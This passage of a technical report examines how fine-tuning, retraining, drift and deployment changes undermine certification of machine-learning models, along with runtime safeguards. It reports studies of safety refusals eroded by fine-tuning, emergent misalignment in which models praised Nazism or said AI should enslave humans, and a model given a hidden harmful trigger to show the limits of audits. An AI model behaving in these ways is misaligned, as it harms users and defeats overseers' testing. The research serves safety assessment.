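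A probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the probes may partly detect differences in style. Checks with requests of equal length and from other sources gave the same contrast, which makes that explanation less likely.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took a fine-tuned model that had stopped refusing and replaced its final layer's output at the start of the reply with the output from the version before fine-tuning. This restored 96.9% of the earlier preference for refusing over complying. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on ten safety examples brought harmful replies back to 0%. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what is harmful, so that knowledge must have survived the benign fine-tuning.

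Safety training had suppressed the model's harmful answers without removing its ability to produce them. Fine-tuning weakened that suppression, so the model answered harmful requests it had previously refused.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026; first reported in 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. When the researchers asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans in about 20% of its answers. The original model never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version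 of the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Models trained the same way on secure code did not show the effect. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code also did not show it if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content. The models trained on insecure code also typically kept refusing openly harmful requests, while models trained to stop refusing did not become broadly misaligned. A test of refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

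The effect is less general than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the eight questions behind the 20% figure were chosen because they gave interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was only 6%. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models with 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting that alignment declined in all four models tested, including Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. Experiments on small models may therefore understate the risk for the largest ones.

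Researchers disagree about whether this is a new fault. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes it as the erosion of earlier safety training. In support, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more. But Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had never had safety training, so erosion cannot be the whole explanation. Certifiers are safest treating the fault as new, because the behaviour appears on questions that the original model answered without any problem.

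### The return of unlearned knowledge

If refusals are only a layer in front of dangerous knowledge, a developer might try to remove the knowledge itself. Unlearning methods train a model until it can no longer answer questions about a chosen subject. Later fine-tuning on harmless data can partly reverse unlearning too.

*BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned hazardous biology but regained some of it after fine-tuning on general text. They regained more when the new text overlapped more with the unlearned material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten content from separate, benign data.

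*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tracked the weights of networks that had learned logical clauses. When the researchers erased one clause and then fine-tuned on unrelated ones, the weights moved back almost exactly along the direction in which the erasure had pushed them. The same happened in the two-weight example, where the patch lowered the second weight by 0.2 and fine-tuning raised it by the same amount. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a similar theory, in which new data revives old knowledge if training on one strongly affects the other. The theory covers knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, but not through its initial training.

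Some of the apparent recovery may be ordinary learning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on related data can teach the supposedly forgotten facts to a model that never knew them. Recovery is also often incomplete. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text still did much worse than the original model on hazardous biology and hacking questions. Unlearning may therefore reduce a risk, but a developer cannot assume that the knowledge is gone.

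### Mixing safety data into the training

The most direct countermeasure is to keep training on the old requirement along with the new task. In the two-weight example, suppose training adds 0.2·b and also subtracts 0.2·a. The weights become (1.14, 0.4) and the score of a is −0.17, so the patch holds. But the score of b rises only from 0.6 to 0.628, instead of to 0.808. The two updates point in nearly opposite directions, so the customer gets much less of the intended learning.

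Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data gives only partial protection. When Qi and colleagues did this with the Alpaca data in 2023, the rate of harmful replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples and to 19.7% with 500. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues got much better results by adding safety examples after the fine-tuning instead of during it.

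Mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning set can also hide a fault. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code diluted with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, at most 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the instructions asked for answers in the form of program code, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. Models trained on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code also looked fine on standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

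### Limiting how far the weights move

Developers can also restrict the fine-tuning itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights in place and trains a small, simple correction to them. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with retraining all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca examples. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Fine-tuning | Harmful replies | MMLU score |
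|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

LoRA protects well when there is little fine-tuning data, but less well as the amount grows. The last row should worry a certifier most, because that model gives harmful replies to almost half of the harmful requests but has lost only three points of general knowledge, so it would look normal on most tests. A developer would notice if a model had dropped almost to guessing on MMLU, and would not release it.

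In 2024 Qi and colleagues tested a more targeted restriction, based on the finding about opening words. They changed the training objective so that the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a reply could not move far from those of the original model. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three ordinary tasks. Before this fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies to 1.5% of requests.

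| Task | Harmful replies, standard | Harmful replies, restricted | Task score, standard | Task score, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The restriction lowers scores only slightly on the first two tasks, but by more than four points on the mathematics problems, where it prevents only a small loss of safety. Standard fine-tuning hardly reduced refusals in a second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, so there was little loss for the restriction to prevent.

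When Hwang and colleagues penalised changes to an image model's important weights or to its outputs, fine-tuning improved accuracy on other unusual kinds of picture by about three points instead of 1.3. Averaging the weights of the original and several fine-tuned models raised the gain to 3.9 points, but this required training several models to produce one.

Stopping training early is another way to limit the change. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and looked for the last one without a statistically significant loss of alignment. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because their models kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared. The two results are compatible, since a developer may be willing to give up the last few percent. But a loss that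 is not statistically significant may still be real. The last such copy also came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 of 40, so developers would have to run alignment tests throughout each training run to find it.

### Retesting and tamper-resistant training

None of these methods makes it safe to skip testing. The fine-tuned model has to pass the tests for all the old requirements, including those that seem unrelated to the new task. The results of Cao and colleagues varied so much between seeds that testing one version does not cover another. If a company fine-tunes a separate model for each customer, its testing costs grow with every customer.

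Retesting can also miss faults. To catch faults like those Dubiński and colleagues found, testers should include prompts in the style of the training data, which requires knowing what the data contained. Deliberate tampering is harder to catch. In 2023 Qi and colleagues built a model with a hidden trigger to show the limits of a safety audit. The model gave harmful replies to 4.2% of requests without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of requests with it.

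Ideally, the original developer would train the model so that later fine-tuning could not undo its safeguards, but there is little evidence that this can be done. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful reply. Fine-tuning on benign data then weakened its safeguards less, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo them. The safety training also slightly lowered the model's win rate in a comparison of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged safety training that suppresses harmful text about three times as strongly over the whole reply, well beyond the opening words. This deeper training should be harder to undo, but a certifier would first want to see it survive many different rounds of fine-tuning.

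### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

A base model is approved on evidence about one set of weights, and fine-tuning produces another. A robustness certificate is calculated from the exact weights, so it no longer applies once they change. For example, a proof that the two-weight model answers "no" to input a with weights (1, 0.4) does not show how it will answer with weights (1.04, 0.6). A record of safe operation carries over only if an assessor has good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. In the sample of Cao and colleagues, 61% of the fine-tuned versions were clearly worse at refusing harmful requests. A change impact analysis cannot narrow down what to retest either, because weights have no traceability links. Approval of a base model therefore cannot extend to its fine-tuned versions, though its test suite and documentation remain useful for assessing them.

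The organisation that fine-tunes and deploys a model should have to show that the result is safe, since it chose the new data and knows how people will use the product. Many are poorly prepared to do this. In 2023, Qi and colleagues described a hypothetical company that turns a general chatbot into a tutor for high school students. The company trusts the original safety training and takes no further precautions, so it does not notice that fine-tuning has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. It could then be legally liable for what the tutor tells a student.

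The original developer also keeps some responsibility, depending on how much control it has over the fine-tuning. When customers upload data to a provider that trains and hosts the model, they often cannot see the weights or choose the training method. The provider can mix in safety data, run its own tests and withhold a model that fails them, so it should be responsible for those steps. A developer that publishes its weights loses that control, but it can still publish its safety tests and state which changes would invalidate its evidence. Whether a fine-tuned model legally counts as a new product depends on each sector's rules.

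## Data drift, retraining and other changes after release

A model can become less reliable even if nobody fine-tunes it, because the world around it changes. Its developer can retrain it on newer data, which will probably improve it, but the certifier has not approved the new weights.

Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, interviewed engineers, assessors and researchers and found that AI systems change by accident, through updates, or by design if they keep learning in use. As an example of accidental change, they cite a model that the grocery delivery company Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what people bought.

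### How the world moves away from a model

The probability of meeting an input x whose correct answer is y has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

After a model is released, some inputs can become more or less common, and the likelihood that a given answer is right for an input can also change.

Covariate shift is a change in only the distribution of inputs, p(x). Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a hospital that replaces its records software, so that the same patient information reaches the model in a new format. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examined a similar case with ultrasound scans for breast cancer. After an update to the imaging software, some diagnostic models still worked well and others generalised poorly.

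Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), which means the same input has a new correct answer. It turns correct answers into errors however good the model was at first, whereas covariate shift does harm only if the model handles the newly common inputs badly. Brecker and colleagues mention the property company Zillow, whose model overestimated house values because nobody had adjusted it to a changing market. Zillow lost $304 million and closed its home-buying business in November 2021.

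A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, and doctors respond with treatment that prevents half of the 40 expected cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the developer retrains it on these records, it will learn to predict a 20% risk for such patients, and doctors may no longer give them early treatment. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which a model's influence on treatment made its predictions less accurate over time.

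### A hospital model that lost count of beds

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a frozen model with versions retrained every six or three months. The models used information from emergency triage to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The researchers trained the frozen model on data from 2016 and 2017, then ran it and the retrained versions on records from 2018 to 2023.

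| Measure | Training data, 2016–2017 | Frozen, 2018–2023 | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 83.0% | 85.9% | 85.7% |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to one who was not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. By both measures the frozen model seemed to improve slightly, although the retrained versions did better. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The first figure is misleadingly low because it comes from the training data, but an error of seven beds a day still matters to a hospital.

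AUROC can miss this kind of error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If 300 patients arrive each day and every predicted risk is 2.5 percentage points too high, the ranking stays the same but the forecast is 7.5 beds too high. Most of the deterioration occurred between 2020 and 2022. Quarterly retraining was no better than half-yearly retraining, so the more frequent updates would have created extra work for a certifier without clear benefit.

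Other medical models have decayed much faster or more slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The oldest model had an AUROC of 0.852 and the newest 0.878. AUROC does not measure whether the predicted risks still matched the observed rates.

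At the other extreme, *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports that AUROC fell from 0.924 on data from 2020 to 2023 to 0.586 on data from 2024, which included only 60 cases. The share of infections that were resistant had halved, from 75.7% to 37.6%. That alone would not lower the AUROC, which measures how often a model ranks a resistant case above a non-resistant one, so something else must have changed too, or the first score was too optimistic. Because models decay at such different rates, a certifier cannot set one expiry date for all of them.

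### Regressions

Retraining causes a different problem. A regression is an error that a new version makes and the previous version did not. Suppose a developer tests two versions on the same 10,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right (9,500 cases) | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong (500 cases) | 250 | 250 |

The update fixed 250 cases and broke 150, so more than a third of the new version's 400 errors are on cases the old version got right. Nobody could work this out from the two accuracy figures, which would be the same with any number of regressions from 0 to 400. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, there would be about 380 regressions (4% of the 9,500 cases the old version got right).

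In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured regressions in image classifiers, meaning the share of all test images that the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong. They trained the same small network twice on ImageNet. Both versions had an error rate of about 30%, but 6.44% of images regressed between the first and the second. Replacing the small network with a larger one cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, but 4.89% of images regressed. The larger network corrected the small one's errors on about 9.3% of images, and the regressions offset more than half of that gain.

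Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open-weight language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They calculated regressions as a share of the answers the old version got right, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Yan and colleagues. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

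| Update | MMLU-Pro: accuracy change (points) | MMLU-Pro: correct answers lost | GSM8K: accuracy change (points) | GSM8K: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

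Some of the correct answers lost on MMLU-Pro were probably lucky guesses, because the old versions answered without writing out any reasoning and got only 28% to 42% of the questions right. The mathematics results are better evidence. Mistral's accuracy rose by almost 13 points, but the new version still missed nearly a quarter of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

A newer model can also do worse overall with prompts written for an older one. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how well a passage answers a search query. With one prompt, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 Mini, but with another prompt it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A company that switches to a newer model therefore has to test it with the prompts the company uses.

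### Training methods that reduce regressions

Yan and colleagues reduced regressions by making the new network imitate the old one, mainly where the old one was right. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

Σ (1 + 5cᵢ) · D(new(xᵢ), old(xᵢ))

D is the distance between the two networks' outputs on the example xᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 if the old network was right and 0 otherwise. The penalty for departing from a correct old answer is therefore six times the penalty for departing from a wrong one. The table compares methods for the small network trained twice.

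| Method | Regressions, share of all images | Error rate of new version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| More weight on examples the old version got right | 5.72% | 29.34% |
| Imitating all old outputs equally | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Averaging 16 networks in each version | 1.70% | 25.98% |

Averaging works best, but it takes 16 times as much computation in use and requires the old version to have been built the same way. The new version still gets 170 of every 10,000 images wrong that the old version got right.

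Later methods make similar trade-offs. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that caps regressions and trains the best model within that cap. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that gain new classes. Its method protects performance on the old classes but may leave the model worse at the new ones.

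Sheng and Lu kept the old model in service and sent it the 10% of requests on which the new model seemed most likely to regress. Accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points in three trials. The gains were limited because the old model also failed on requests that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals used to pick these requests after seeing the results, so a developer would probably gain less.

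### Changes made without retraining

A developer can change a model's answers without further training. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of its weighted inputs is above zero. With three inputs of 1 and weights of 0.34, 0.34 and −0.66, the sum is 0.02 and the answer is "yes". Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the answer becomes "no". Inputs whose sums are far enough from zero keep their answers, so average accuracy may barely change even though the model now gets some borderline cases wrong that it used to get right.

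New hardware or software libraries can also change a model's outputs, because they may round or add numbers differently. Small differences appear even in ordinary use. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks and got slightly different probabilities for the next token each time. They attribute such variation to differences between processors and to the other requests a processor is handling at the same time.

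Many language-model products search a document collection and give the model the passages they find. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced a keyword search method with each of three newer ones and left the rest of the system unchanged. On one set of 3,452 questions, the best replacement found a relevant passage among its top ten results for 1,422 questions where the old method had failed, but failed on 63 of the 1,600 where the old method had succeeded. When only the top result counted, the replacements lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of earlier successes, depending on the method and the collection. Combining the rankings of the old method and the best replacement cut the 63 losses to 12, but reduced the net gain from 1,359 questions to 997. These figures measure whether the search found a relevant passage, which does not always determine whether the model answers correctly.

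The system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider adds to every conversation, can change too. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. A certifier who approved only the model's weights would have had no reason to reassess the product after any of these changes.

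### Hosted models

Customers who use a model over the internet may not know that it has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*).

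Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply and checked for sudden shifts. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 models, or roughly one per model every 14 months. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, where customers might expect exactly the published weights. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and the two providers that replied would not give details.

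OpenAI attaches an identifier to some answers to show which configuration produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these identifiers by repeatedly sending the same prompt under six model names over two months in 2026. They found between 37 and 223 different configurations for each name, including dated names that are supposed to refer to a fixed version.

Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in the 19 models they tracked on OpenAI's own service in 2025, so many configuration changes may have little effect on a model's answers. But an assessor still can't tell which configuration produced a test result.

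Outsiders can check more and more cheaply whether a provider has changed its model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports using a few hundred requests to detect a provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to another model. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider who recognises the test prompts could evade such checks. They suggest that providers run models on secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and settings. This would give certifiers a fixed version of the model to approve, but only if providers cooperate. A company can also run its own copy of an open-weight model and control the updates.

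### Update opacity

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a model's behaviour. For example, a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and gets one diagnosis, but after an update gets a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. A doctor who works at two hospitals can also get different diagnoses from their copies of the model at the same time, if each hospital has updated its copy on local data.

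The doctor cannot assume that the newer answer is right. In the example with 10,000 cases, exactly one version is right in 400 cases, and the new version is the right one in only 250 of those (62.5%). Users also learn from experience when to rely on a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model until they had adjusted to the new version. An update could therefore improve a model's own accuracy but temporarily make a clinic's decisions worse.

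A doctor using an updated model needs to know what changed between versions, which explanations of individual answers do not show. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that developers should not keep updates secret, but should not announce every one either, because users would stop reading the announcements. They propose thresholds, so that users hear only about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. Different users would get different information, since a doctor in an emergency has no time to read technical documents. The proposal works only if developers can tell which changes matter, and an average score is a poor guide to that. A list of the kinds of case the model now handles worse would be more useful to a doctor.

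### Reusing tests and proofs

After an update, a developer can reuse the old test cases and their correct answers, but not the old results. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every test done before the first release whenever a model is refined. This also applies to updates under a change plan that a regulator has approved in advance.

*AEGIS* shows how such a regression suite might work for a model that predicts sepsis. It tests every new version on the same 4,067 patients and rejects any that detects less than 65% of sepsis cases. The researchers ran 11 assessments to demonstrate the procedure and did not claim that the model was fit for clinical use. A minimum score does not limit regressions, because a new version could detect the same share of cases but miss patients whom the old one caught. The suite should therefore also compare the versions patient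 by patient. If the new version makes no errors on 3,000 representative cases that the old version got right, the developer can claim with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that it will get fewer than one in 1,000 such cases wrong.

A fixed test set also goes out of date. It shows whether a new version still handles the old cases, but developers need recent cases to see whether the task has changed. If they repeatedly choose the version that scores best on the same test set, the score will overstate how well that version performs on new cases.

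Incremental verification tries to reuse earlier proofs. Branch-and-bound showed that the output of the small network

w = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The requirement was a limit of 2.5, so the proof leaves a margin of 0.5. Suppose an update changes each of the four weights on the inputs by at most η. Each sum in brackets then moves by at most 2η, a ReLU unit never enlarges a change, and w moves by at most 4η. The requirement still holds without a new proof as long as η is at most 0.125.

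This argument suits compression, because the developer knows in advance how much rounding can change each weight. It is much less useful after full retraining, which can change weights a lot, and in deep networks, where each layer can amplify the change. If an update alters only the last layer, a verifier can reuse the bounds it calculated for the earlier layers. The old proof covers only the old requirement, so it cannot help if concept drift has made that requirement wrong.

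### Monitoring without correct answers

Developers can watch for drift after release by monitoring a model's inputs or its results. Input monitoring is quick and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it cannot detect pure concept drift, in which the inputs look the same as before. It can also flag harmless changes. Monitoring results avoids both problems, but someone has to find out the correct answers. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European regulators stress monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor models routinely.

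How long it takes to learn whether a model was right depends on the task. A hospital learns within hours or days whether an emergency patient was admitted, but a cancer missed in a scan may not be discovered for years. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system for reading mammograms, followed women for 39 months to identify such cases. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 British screening sites, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate its threshold for flagging scans. Developers also update commercial mammography models regularly, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes, so by the time the outcomes are known, the version that read the scans may no longer be in use.

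Experts can shorten the delay by checking a random sample of cases, but small samples reveal only large declines. If a model's accuracy is 95% and experts check 1,000 cases a month, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.7 points. A fall to 90% would be obvious within a month, but a fall to 94% could easily go unnoticed.

Even complete and prompt results can mislead if people act on the model's warnings. In the sepsis example, the model predicted 40 cases and the hospital saw 20. The hospital cannot tell from those numbers whether the treatment worked or the model was wrong. To find out, it would need comparable patients whose doctors did not see the warnings, which is hard to justify when the warnings may save lives.

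## Limiting how much a system depends on its model

If developers cannot show that a model is reliable enough, they can try to build a system that stays safe when the model is wrong. Certifiers approve aircraft, not networks, so defenders of this approach argue that the evidence should concern the whole system. The argument rests on a simple product:

rate of dangerous failures = rate of model errors × probability that the safeguards miss an error

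Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the safeguards may miss at most one error in a million. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without an error are enough to support the claim about the model, so most of the evidence needed is about the safeguards. They have to work when the model is wrong, which may also be when they are weakest. For example, if a pilot is meant to catch the model's errors, fog that hides a runway from the camera also hides it from the pilot.

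### A narrow domain and a detector at its edge

The operational domain is the set of conditions under which a system is approved to work. For example, a developer could limit a runway detector to daylight and dry weather at 20 named airports. Images that represent those conditions are much easier to collect than images of every runway in all weather. But the system then has to detect when it leaves the domain and respond safely.

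Simple instruments can check some of the limits. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems, mention a drone's photocell, which detects when the light is too poor. Glare or unfamiliar runway markings are harder to recognise, so developers use out-of-domain detectors, which estimate how closely an input resembles the training data and reject it if the resemblance is too weak. One common measure is the network's confidence in its top label. Another is how far its internal outputs are from their usual values.

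Researchers usually set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of the images from the domain, then count how many outside images it wrongly accepts. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on an accurate ImageNet classifier. The table shows the best detector for each set of outside images.

| Outside images | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
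| NINCO, a set checked by hand | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest older set | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its thousand classes. One shows a small striped fish labelled "electric ray". People had already mislabelled these pictures, so they are harder than most. Some older sets contain pictures that do belong to ImageNet's classes, which makes the detectors look worse than they are. But choosing the best detector for each set makes them look better than they would in use, because a developer would have to choose one in advance.

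The lowest error rate on the new set, 51%, came from a model that compared each picture with the names of the ImageNet classes and of thousands of similar things that a language model had listed. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the objects outside the ImageNet classes, the rate fell to 6%. Detection therefore works much better for objects that somebody has named in advance.

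Accepting only 95% of normal images also causes too many false alarms for continuous use. A runway detector that reads ten images per second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Raising the acceptance rate to 99% lets more outside images through. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that most methods then wrongly accept over 30% of even the "easy" outside images. Even at 95%, the best method in an almond-inspection task accepted 93.4% of rye flakes and 79.4% of blanched peanuts.

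A detector that misses 17% of images from outside the model's domain cuts the errors they cause by a factor of about six, far short of a million. It doesn't reduce errors on images inside the domain. Developers may also have to recalibrate the detector's threshold whenever they change the model, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that attackers could trigger the detector to force the system into a reduced mode.

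### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance places safety limits on the model's actions instead of its inputs. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known version, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether the system is about to violate a limit. If it is, the monitor switches to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified by conventional methods. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems (2021)* notes that the complex controller could be a neural network or even a human pilot.

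Suppose a neural network flies an unmanned aircraft that must never go below 300 metres. The backup controller can only pull up, with an upward acceleration a of 5 m/s². The monitor checks the height and rate of descent ten times per second, and a takeover takes up to half a second. The network can therefore stay in control for up to T = 0.6 seconds after a check, and in that time it could steepen the descent with a downward acceleration b of up to 5 m/s². If the aircraft is descending at speed v, the most height it can lose before it levels out is

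d = vT + ½bT² + (v + bT)²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second this is 12 + 0.9 + 52.9 = 65.8 metres, so the monitor has to take over at a height of 365.8 metres. At 10 metres per second it can wait until 323.8 metres. The claim that the aircraft stays above 300 metres now rests on five other claims:

- The height and descent readings are accurate to within a known error, which engineers add to d.
- The network cannot push the aircraft down harder than 5 m/s².
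- The aircraft can pull up at 5 m/s² even when it is heavily loaded or covered in ice.
- The monitor and the switch always work in time.
- A height of 300 metres clears everything on the ground.

Engineers can test or calculate all of these without knowing how well the network flies, so the argument would hold even if the network failed every hour.

Aviation used this idea before neural networks. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup only has to keep the system safe, not do everything the main controller does.

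Developers may not need to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that step with checks during operation. They proved that their design prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee for real F-16s depends on how closely they match the aircraft behaviour assumed in the proof.

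The approach works less well when the monitor needs information that only a model can supply. An altimeter can measure height, but a monitor that stops a car from hitting pedestrians needs their positions. If it gets them from the same network that steers the car, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore keep machine learning out of the monitor in their example and recommend giving the monitor different input data. A laser scanner could detect whether the road ahead is empty without recognising what is on it, but a monitor that relied on the scanner might also stop the car for a plastic bag.

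Some systems also have no safe fallback. A car can usually stop and an aircraft can break off a landing, but a diagnostic model can only withhold its answer, and the patient still needs a diagnosis. Where a fallback does exist, a monitor that switches to it too early interrupts normal operation and may create new dangers, such as sudden braking in traffic. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The guarantee also covers only the stated limit, so the aircraft in the example stays above 300 metres but could still fly to the wrong city.

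### Models that vote

If two models fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, both fail on the same input with probability

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

A system with two models can only detect that they disagree. A system with three can take a majority vote, which fails only if at least two models are wrong. The probability of that is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar example in which five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, and their majority vote is right 99.1% of the time.

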